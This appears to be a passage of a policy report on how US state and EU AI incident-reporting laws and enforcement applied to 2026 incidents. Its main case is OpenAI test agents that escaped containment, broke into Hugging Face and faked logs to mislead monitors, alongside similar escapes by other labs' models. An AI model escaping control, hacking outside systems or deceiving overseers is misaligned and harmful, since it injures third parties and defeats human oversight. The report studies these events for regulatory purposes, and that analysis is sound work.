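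According to KQED, Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own tests were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and told the public the next day.

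The table applies each definition to these facts. RAISE was not yet in force in July, but its definition is the same as California's.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: compromised weights | Not met | No known death or injury |
| State laws: catastrophic harm | Not met | Far below the required scale |
| State laws: loss of control | Not met | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
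| State laws: deception | Arguable | Depends mainly on "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| AI Act: serious incident | Probably not met | No sign of serious harm of the four listed kinds |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably met | Agents broke into another company's systems, though OpenAI could dispute the model's coverage |

OpenAI has signed the EU Code, so it may have had to report the incident to the AI Office. It could argue that it didn't have to, because the main model was still in research and had never reached the European market. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and which OpenAI had already released. The Code also doesn't specify how large a breach must be to count as serious.

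### Did the agents' deception count?

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might have deceived OpenAI or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. Public accounts didn't yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Evidence that emerged in August makes the case for deception much stronger, because an agent that fakes its own log misleads the people monitoring it. The agents also fairly clearly subverted OpenAI's controls, since OpenAI itself describes how they got around them.

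The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to find out whether its models could exploit software flaws in a controlled environment, not whether they would falsify records or attack an uninvolved company. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test invites a model to get around obstacles, but the exclusion requires a closer match between the test and the behaviour.

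The hardest requirement is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted that this incident did, because the financial damage was limited and far short of the mass injury or billion-dollar loss in the statute. They added that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions.

The opposite argument is that the incident showed agents doing what lawmakers feared. The definition of catastrophic risk covers catastrophes that result from a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or from a model evading its developer's control. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that, on a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, the models had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't answer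 Fortune's specific questions about this. An official finding that the models had reached that level would make it difficult to deny that risk had increased.

The statutes don't specify the baseline for measuring the increase. Suppose a company estimated the yearly chance of its model causing a billion-dollar cyberattack at 1 in 10,000 before the incident and 1 in 1,000 afterwards. One lawyer could call the tenfold rise material. Another could argue that the chance was still only 0.1 percent, and a third that the model had been equally dangerous all along and the company had only just noticed. The word "demonstrates" slightly favours the first lawyer, because evidence can demonstrate a risk that already existed.

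The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services took the narrower reading. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow's conclusion carries weight because his office receives the reports, but it isn't a court ruling, and he spoke 16 days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their detailed findings.

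Nobody has publicly identified a report about the break-in filed under SB 53 or the EU rules. OpenAI could have filed one voluntarily, and California and the EU would normally have kept it confidential. Californian officials' remarks suggest that OpenAI had no duty to file, but they do not show that it filed nothing.

If the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had 15 days from 20 July to report it in California, until 4 August. The EU Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July if its law had been in force. OpenAI made its public announcement on 21 July, before all three deadlines. A stricter deadline would have made little difference if OpenAI really did first learn the essential facts on 20 July.

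OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, Mission Local reports, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. These signs concerned earlier behaviour in its test environments, not the attack on Hugging Face, but a regulator might ask whether any of that behaviour was itself a reportable incident.

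The outside investigation can't settle this, because METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They also looked at only a short period, which Mission Local gives as 26 June to 13 July and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that it was still an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". A regulator would need to know this to decide when a reporting deadline began.

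### Other incidents came to light more slowly

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had also left their test environments and broken into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The breaches dated back to April. In another case, the Australian government learned in September that Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June. The public also learned in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, Mission Local reports.

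Delays of several months would exceed all the ordinary deadlines if the developers had recognised a reportable incident at the start. But Mission Local concludes that SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic or German cases, and the same problems would arise in the Medicare case. Unauthorised access alone doesn't meet any part of the state definition. Without a known injury, each case would depend on whether a model had deceived its developer and whether the event showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

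The EU Code could treat the Medicare and Anthropic cases differently from the state laws. If the breaches were serious, a signatory would have five days to report them after learning that its model was involved. A breach of health records could also meet the EU AI Act's own definition of a serious incident if it violated EU duties that protect fundamental rights. However, if the case involved only Australian records, EU law might not apply.

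California alleges that in a later incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent escaped its restricted environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. The evaluation exclusion wouldn't apply, because OpenAI couldn't argue that a training run was part of an evaluation designed to elicit deception. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but staff didn't stop the run for another two hours. The company later paused training of its most capable models. Whether it had to report the incident would still depend on the other requirements.

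NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time the state sued in November. No court has tested these claims, and the 80 include failures much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. But if the figures are right, the public had heard about only about a third of the incidents, and the state learned the total by investigating the company, not from its own incident-reporting system.

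### Reporting depends on monitoring

A developer can report only the incidents it notices. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents that meet the legal definition. One monitors its AI agents closely and finds nine, while the other finds two. Both comply by reporting what they find, but the first company spends more on monitoring, files more reports and gets more questions from officials.

A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but neither California nor New York specifies how closely the developer must watch its models, which weakens incident reporting as a common minimum. NPR reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards it uses for released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.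 The company could have detected the behaviour sooner if it had used those safeguards in the test.

Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with voluntary disclosure, because a company that offers information invites more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. OpenAI made a related complaint when California sued it, telling NPR that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. California, however, accuses the company of revealing too little. A broad reporting duty would reduce the extra scrutiny that openness brings, since competitors would have to disclose similar incidents too.

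The monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed to California in August would partly address the problem. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the attack on Hugging Face and probably the breaches that Anthropic disclosed. It would not cover a model that escaped its developer's monitoring but did nothing to outsiders. The state also wouldn't learn what developers found unless the law required them to report it.

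Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that reveal unexpected abilities in dangerous fields, or a failure of safety or security, without having to prove deception or loss of control. Officials often need a report to decide whether either occurred, so requiring that proof before a report is sent defeats the report's purpose. Arnold and Llerena also want regulators to have the power to make rules and investigate, because the short description the states require isn't enough to determine details such as how hard the test environment was to escape.

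The usual objection to a broad definition is that it would overwhelm officials with minor reports and distract engineers during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full account later, with periodic summaries for less urgent events. Even if OpenAI had reported all 80 incidents, and four other large developers had each reported as many, the state would have received 400 reports. A handful of specialists could read and sort that many, though they would struggle to investigate them all.

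Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. Calvin also regretted losing SB 1047's audits, which might have uncovered weak controls beforehand. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, says that how to sort incident information is one of the main choices California faces in running SB 53, and that the state must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

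### Who can read the reports

Incident reports in both states are exempt from public-records laws, so a company can't request a competitor's report to check whether it has the same weakness. But confidentiality makes companies more willing to describe security flaws.

Officials can share the reports with other parts of government. In California, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or suitable state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, according to AGORA's copy of the text. New York's office may consider those risks but doesn't have to. It must consider sending reports to the Attorney General. Copies it passes to other agencies remain exempt from disclosure under New York's public-records law.

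Neither statute requires officials to warn other developers or the owners of vulnerable systems. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to issue such warnings when it is safe. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside experts helped explain what had happened because the companies had published some of the facts. The experts could not have done this if the companies had only reported confidentially to one state office.

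### Using a federal rule instead

A developer may one day be able to meet the state reporting duties by following a federal rule. Each state's office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and its purpose is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The developer must then tell the state that it intends to comply this way.

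Because the states' deadlines differ, a federal rule might satisfy one state but not the other. A 72-hour federal deadline could satisfy both. A 15-day deadline would match California's, but New York could hardly treat it as equivalent to its own 72-hour deadline. Developers would then have to follow New York's rule separately.

A developer that chose to follow a federal rule would still be subject to state enforcement. If the developer declared that it would follow a designated guidance document and then failed to, it would break state law, even if the federal government treated the document as voluntary. Each state must also cancel the designation if the federal requirements no longer meet the state's conditions.

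Only New York requires developers to send the state a copy of each federally required incident report when they file the original. California expressly allows the designation of a federal system that doesn't send reports to the state, so a developer could comply with SB 53 without California's office seeing any of its incident reports. Both states let only federal rules substitute for their own, so a report to the EU's AI Office would not count in either.

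### The first public totals

California's yearly reports of anonymised incident information begin on 1 January 2027, and New York's begin a year later. Both cover only incidents that state officials have reviewed, and officials don't have to review suspected incidents reported by the public.

California's first report may contain little about the best-known incidents of 2026. If officials continue to hold that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold, they have no duty to include it, and the report could list zero incidents even if dozens of escapes from test environments had occurred. Because there are few large developers, readers might also identify a company from one sentence about an unusual incident. Officials may therefore give only totals and leave out the details that would help other developers prevent a repeat.

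## Penalties, regulators and enforcement so far

In California, a developer that hides a reportable incident or breaks a promise in its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a company up to $600 million if its yearly turnover is $20 billion. A fine deters a developer only if it outweighs the gain from breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out.

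### The maximum fines

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Developer with $20 billion turnover | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $600 million |
| Frontier developer with $100 million turnover | None | None | €15 million |
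| Who imposes it | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues | The European Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |

The $20 billion developer takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum equals 11 days of its turnover.

The earlier version of RAISE would have let New York's Attorney General seek fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as court orders against the developer, according to PYMNTS. The 2026 amendment cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

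Comparing maximum fines exaggerates the difference between the EU and the states. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach. The fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must consider commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. Both states also tie the amount to the severity of the violation, so a late document would probably cost a company much less than $1 million.

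The state fines could also add up, because neither statute explains how to count violations. If a company promises in its framework to review its monitoring logs every week and then skips the reviews for a year, a court might count one violation or 52. The maximum fine would be $1 million or $52 million in California, and $1 million or $154 million in New York. The $154 million figure would be lower if the company persuaded the court that a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already penalized an earlier one.

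### What a fine has to outweigh

Suppose the $20 billion developer can make an extra $50 million in profit by releasing a model a month early, without the outside tests it promised in its framework. Even if California is certain to catch it, a $1 million fine for a single violation would leave the company with $49 million of that profit. If the chance of paying is 25 percent, the expected fine is $250,000.

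The EU's maximum fine of $600 million would outweigh the same gain of about $50 million if the chance of paying it were more than about 8 percent. If the company expected a fine of only $60 million, the chance would have to exceed 83 percent. The EU's larger fines therefore deter a developer only if it believes the Commission will impose them.

A company can also save money by not reporting an incident. Suppose it discovers a reportable incident that no outsider has noticed, and estimates a 20 percent chance that California will find out. The expected fine for hiding the incident is then at most $200,000. If reporting would bring $5 million in legal fees and lost sales, a company that counted only these costs would not report it.

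A company stands to lose much besides these fines. A lawsuit lets the state obtain internal records, and customers may leave a company that a court has found to have lied about safety. A cover-up could also add other legal claims to the original breach. These consequences may matter more to a large developer than the fine, but they depend on publicity, how much customers care about safety and how easily they can switch.

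### Duties without fines

In AGORA's text of SB 53, the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers and covers four kinds of breach: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and not following the developer's own framework. RAISE's penalty clause covers the same breaches and has the same restriction. Because the document must be "compliant", a state could seek a fine for a framework that omits one of the ten required topics, even if the company published it on time.

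A frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has basic reporting duties and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides a fine if it breaks these rules. Both statutes preserve remedies under other laws, so the state could perhaps sue under general consumer law, but it would have to prove what that law requires.

California's whistleblower rules are an exception. They apply to every frontier developer, and an employee who suffers retaliation can sue even a small one.

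### Who enforces the laws in California

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the confidential summaries about internal use, but it can't fine anyone. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. SB 53 doesn't require the office to tell the Attorney General about a suspected breach.

SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no power to demand further documents or test a model. Its staff can ask questions about a vague incident report, but the statute sets no penalty for a developer that refuses to answer. The Attorney General has broader investigative powers, which he used in September to subpoena OpenAI.

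California has a financial interest in the AI companies it regulates. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state's AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, that money is helping to turn the state's deficit into a surplus. A future attorney general might hesitate to bring a case that could drive such companies away, although the current one, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI.

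### New York's new office, enforcement unit and research centre

New York has set up three bodies, including its regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which is part of the Department of Financial Services. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September, just over three months before RAISE takes effect. Gilman was previously head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

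Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the law. The state had not said how many people the office would eventually employ. Large frontier developers must cover the office's operating costs in proportional shares. If five developers split $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $2.1 million, about twice the maximum fine for a first violation. The actual shares may differ because the budget may include one-off costs and the statute doesn't specify what the proportions are based on.

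To register, a large frontier developer must file its disclosure statement through the state's portal by 1 January and renew it at least every two years. It must file again sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date. DIGIT can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, on a developer that doesn't file or doesn't correct false information. It can also collect any unpaid share of the office's costs.

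At $1,000 a day, a full year without registration would cost a company $365,000 in penalties. The ban on operating a frontier model in New York without registering would harm the company much more if the state could enforce it, but RAISE provides no procedure for shutting a model down. The Attorney General might seek a court order under New York's general law against persistent illegality in business. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers.

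DIGIT's rulemaking power could make the fines more useful. The New York State Senate text lets the office consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. If DIGIT required a detailed account of what went wrong, a large developer that sent two vague sentences might have failed to transmit a "compliant document". The Attorney General could then seek a fine without proving that the incident itself broke the law.

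The New York Attorney General's AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), announced in November, will lead enforcement of RAISE in court. Its head is Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit will also enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images, draft policy proposals and help other investigators with technical questions.

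Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes the New York attorney general's ASSET unit as apparently the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. At the end of November, the unit was still hiring lawyers. It has many other duties, and may find a case about a chatbot that harmed a child more urgent and easier to prove than one about a missing paragraph in a safety framework.

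The third body is the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which Governor Hochul opened in November. It will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) reports that the centre will bring together 80 experts and use the computers of Empire AI, the research consortium that RAISE exempts. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital.

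These experts could help DIGIT recognize a weak test, such as a company measuring its model's biology knowledge with a quiz that last year's models already passed. But RAISE gives neither the centre nor DIGIT a right to examine an unreleased model or a company's full test records. The centre can test publicly available models, but for anything else it depends on the developer's cooperation.

### The AI Office's powers

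The European Commission's AI Office doesn't depend on cooperation to the same extent. Under the AI Act it can act in three ways:

- It can request documents and information. A company that refuses, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks its main duties.
- It can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
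- It can require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold talks with the company, which can offer commitments to resolve the problem.

If a developer writes only that its model "remained below our threshold" for biological weapons, DIGIT could compare that sentence with the developer's framework but would struggle to tell whether the test was sound. The AI Office could demand the complete results and have its own experts repeat the test. If they found a serious risk, the Office could order the developer to improve its protections, even if the developer had followed its framework.

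The Commission's power to restrict a model changes the earlier calculation about early release. If the Commission took the model off the European market for two months, the $50 million developer could lose its market lead and everything it had gained by skipping the tests. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE gives officials a comparable power over a registered developer.

### Protection for employees who report problems

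Employees can raise the chance of detection more than any of these officials, because they may know that a promised test never took place. If the chance of paying the maximum EU fine rose from 5 to 20 percent, the expected cost to the developer with $20 billion in revenue would rise from $30 million to $120 million. In California, the same change would raise the expected cost of one violation from $50,000 to $200,000, so a tip there matters mostly for the wider investigation it might start.

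SB 53 has the most detailed whistleblower rules of the three laws. They protect "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists.

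The protection covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the 10^26 threshold. So a safety researcher could warn the state about a small but dangerous model even though the developer does not have to file a transparency report for it.

An employee who alleges retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a difficult standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and a successful employee can recover legal fees. Large developers must also send monthly updates to anyone who reports through their anonymous internal channel, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any accused in them.

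SB 53's definition of a covered employee excludes many people who might notice a problem. An engineer who maintains the company's computers might see that a test ran for two hours instead of two weeks, but assessing risk may not be part of their job. Such employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which also covers reports of legal violations, but SB 53 doesn't give them access to its special internal reporting channel. It also doesn't mention outside contractors.

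RAISE has no whistleblower section. According to an earlier guide in National Law Review, a previous version would have banned retaliation against employees who told the developer or the Attorney General about serious risks. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, provides much of the missing protection. It protects current and former employees, and many independent contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific public danger. A contractor who tests models might be better protected in New York than under SB 53.

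In September, the office of New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert asking technology workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development through its whistleblower portal. An employee who uses the portal in January will be able to cite specific duties under RAISE.

The EU's AI Act applies the general Whistleblower Directive to breaches of its rules. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through their work. An employer accused of retaliation must justify its action. It is less clear how much this helps someone working for an American developer in San Francisco, where most of the relevant tests may take place.

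California's Attorney General must publish anonymized totals of whistleblower reports each year, starting on 1 January 2027. A year with many employee reports and no incident reports from companies would suggest that employees and companies disagree about what the law requires.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In the best-known allegation of an SB 53 breach, the Midas Project complained in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the company's framework required. OpenAI denied any violation and called the framework's wording ambiguous.

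According to Fortune, the Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. That is a sensible standard for a company that writes its own rules, though it isn't in SB 53. A court would probably start with the framework's text on the release date. If that text supported both readings, OpenAI would have a stronger defence, particularly against a charge of making false statements, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

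The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Neither that office nor a court has publicly decided whether OpenAI broke SB 53, as the complaint alleges. If a court found that OpenAI had both failed to follow its framework and misled the public about complying, the maximum penalty for those two violations would be $2 million.

### State investigations and lawsuits

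The July attack on Hugging Face led to much stronger official action. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, accusing it of failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. Bonta said that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that a subpoena is not a finding that the company broke any rule.

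OpenAI said it looked forward to giving the state information about the incident, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It said it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, notified affected organizations and published its findings. A week earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites.

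California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had earlier called it a "warning shot" and promised to invest more in controlling its agents. No court has ruled on the claims.

The claims that the Los Angeles Times reports, public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, come from general law. Legal 500 also found that states suing over harmful chatbots or intrusions by AI agents have generally relied on broad consumer protection laws.

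Suing under general law has advantages for the state. California's emergency office had already concluded that the attack did not have to be reported under SB 53, whereas a nuisance claim doesn't depend on the definition of a critical safety incident. A judge can also order a company to end a public nuisance, while the only penalty for breaching SB 53's main duties is a fine. But the state has to prove more than a missed deadline or a broken promise, and the case may take years.

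States can also sue AI developers under general law. On 1 June, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. The state seeks damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). That is a hundredth of California's maximum under SB 53, but consumer cases can involve many more violations. If a court counted 60,000 violations, penalties could total $600 million, the same as the EU maximum in the earlier example. Florida has since asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, Tom's Hardware reports.

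These lawsuits may frighten developers more than SB 53's fines do, but they are less predictable. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered other companies' systems during tests, according to cash.ch's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, yet California's November suit is against OpenAI. That may be justified, because the incidents differed in scale and in how the companies responded. Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). A common minimum would still require officials to treat similar conduct alike, and one lawsuit isn't enough to tell whether they do.

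### The EU's first steps and what comes next

The European Commission issued information requests in August 2026, as soon as it gained its enforcement powers. A developer can receive one without being accused of a breach, and a satisfactory answer may end the matter. But a company that conceals something risks a large fine, so a request is a stronger first step than a letter from DIGIT would be.

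New York can't bring a case under RAISE until January, and the regulator and enforcement unit the law will depend on are still hiring. Legal 500 expects state attorneys general to open more AI investigations in 2027, when thirteen new attorneys general take office. Some of them campaigned on AI safety.

A proposal for a second RAISE Act would give New York officials more authority to examine how companies develop models and would require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It could also limit AI companies' computing power. Audits would make it harder to hide a skipped test, but if fines stayed at their present level, the $50 million developer could still decide that a fine would cost less than waiting.

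## Whether the laws have changed how developers compete on safety

Investigations and lawsuits show that officials are active. To work as a common minimum, the laws must also change how developers behave when a rival is close behind. Evidence of this could include a change in conduct after a law takes effect, a larger change among developers the law covers than among those it doesn't, or a company's statement that it acted because of the law.

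The most convincing evidence would come from comparing developers the laws bind with developers they don't. Suppose that between 2025 and 2026, the average delay between release and publication of safety results fell from 12 days to 2 for developers bound by SB 53, and from 20 days to 13 for unbound developers. Something other than the law would probably account for about 7 days of the bound developers' 10-day improvement, leaving 3 that might be due to the law.

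Developers covered by SB 53 are hard to compare with those it leaves out. The law binds the largest American laboratories, and the others, such as some Chinese open-weight companies, also differ from them in funding, customers and political pressure. The public evidence is therefore mostly before-and-after comparisons and companies' explanations. In the most systematic comparison, Zhu found that weakened, removed or relocated commitments made up about the same share of changes before and after January 2026.

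Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI each published a new framework and linked it to California's law, so the law has affected what these companies publish. It is harder to tell whether the laws changed which models developers train, how long they test them or when they release them.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its best-known promise, to pause training temporarily if its protections fell behind its models. In 2023 the company had written that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires" such a pause, according to PC Gamer. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

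Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. If a model reached a threshold before the required protections were ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it had no such measures, it would withdraw the model from customers, or delete the model's weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as the one it couldn't yet secure.

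The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready in time | Temporary measures, then withdrawal or a pause | No general promise to pause; delays in two situations that depend on competitors |
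| Existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still promised, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by governments | Required for models that dramatically speed up AI development | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Model able to do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic must argue that it has reduced the risk of misaligned goals to an acceptable level | No such promise |
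| Regular public reporting | Summaries when it releases a model | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic's main argument was that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This resembles the earlier two-developer example, where a developer that tests alone gets 2 and its rival gets 8.

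In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had expected its thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too simple to prove the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available.

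Anthropic also thought it might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. It cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". It complained that governments had acted slowly and that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

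This is the clearest public case of a developer citing competitors when it loosened a safety promise. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful companies moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". Its decision is therefore evidence about the competition it expected, and doesn't show that a particular rival's release forced it to cut a test.

The old policy was also about to become more demanding. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy updates page that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Once a model crossed that threshold, the old policy would have required a detailed argument that the risks were acceptable. The rewrite removed both the threshold and the requirement, so Anthropic may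 have loosened the promise partly because it would soon have become harder to keep.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. They thought the company was unlikely to have paused anyway, but they still worried about it dropping the promise to pause, because breaking that promise would have brought public scrutiny and keeping it would have shown other companies and governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously.

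### What SB 53 required when the pledge changed

Anthropic's promise to pause was part of its voluntary policy, so SB 53 did not require the company to keep it. The legal duties to follow a framework and justify changes to it apply to Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

Anthropic published detailed reasons immediately in February, but this is weak evidence that SB 53 made the company more open, because it had explained earlier changes too. The 2025 policy already required it to publish a new version before any changes took effect and to list the differences. In October 2024, long before SB 53, the company disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late.

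When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it wrote that the law ensured safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition grew. Two months later it publicly abandoned a major promise. It kept the transparency practices that the law protects, but having to explain the change did not stop the company from making it.

Public criticism had a smaller effect. After readers questioned the wording, Anthropic clarified on 2 April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the policy doesn't list. This statement of intent is much weaker than the old promise. In another revision, Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

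SB 53 may even have given Anthropic a reason to drop its old promise to pause. The law's ban on misleading statements extends beyond the developer's compliance framework, so a company would take a legal risk by repeating a promise it no longer expected to honour. Anthropic did not cite this as a reason, and no public evidence shows that it mattered. If it did, the law made the company's policy both more honest and less restrictive.

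Williams and Freund make a related argument in Anthropic's favour, that dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it and then using an exception when it became inconvenient. The old thresholds also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached one, because the admission would have triggered expensive protections or a pause.

The new risk reports may be a benefit of the laws. Williams and Freund note that the reports' contents look broadly similar to what California's confidential summaries and the EU Code's model reports should contain. Anthropic's reports also cover some internal models, and the company publishes the reports although California would let it keep such information confidential. But Anthropic traces the idea to a safeguards report it published in May 2025, before SB 53 passed, so the law may only have encouraged a practice already developing.

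In its February explanation, Anthropic presented SB 53, RAISE and the EU Code as successes because they required developers to publish frameworks, as its own policy had encouraged. It also listed weak government action among its reasons for dropping the pledge. So although Anthropic supported these laws, it thought they left too much competitive pressure for it to promise to pause alone.

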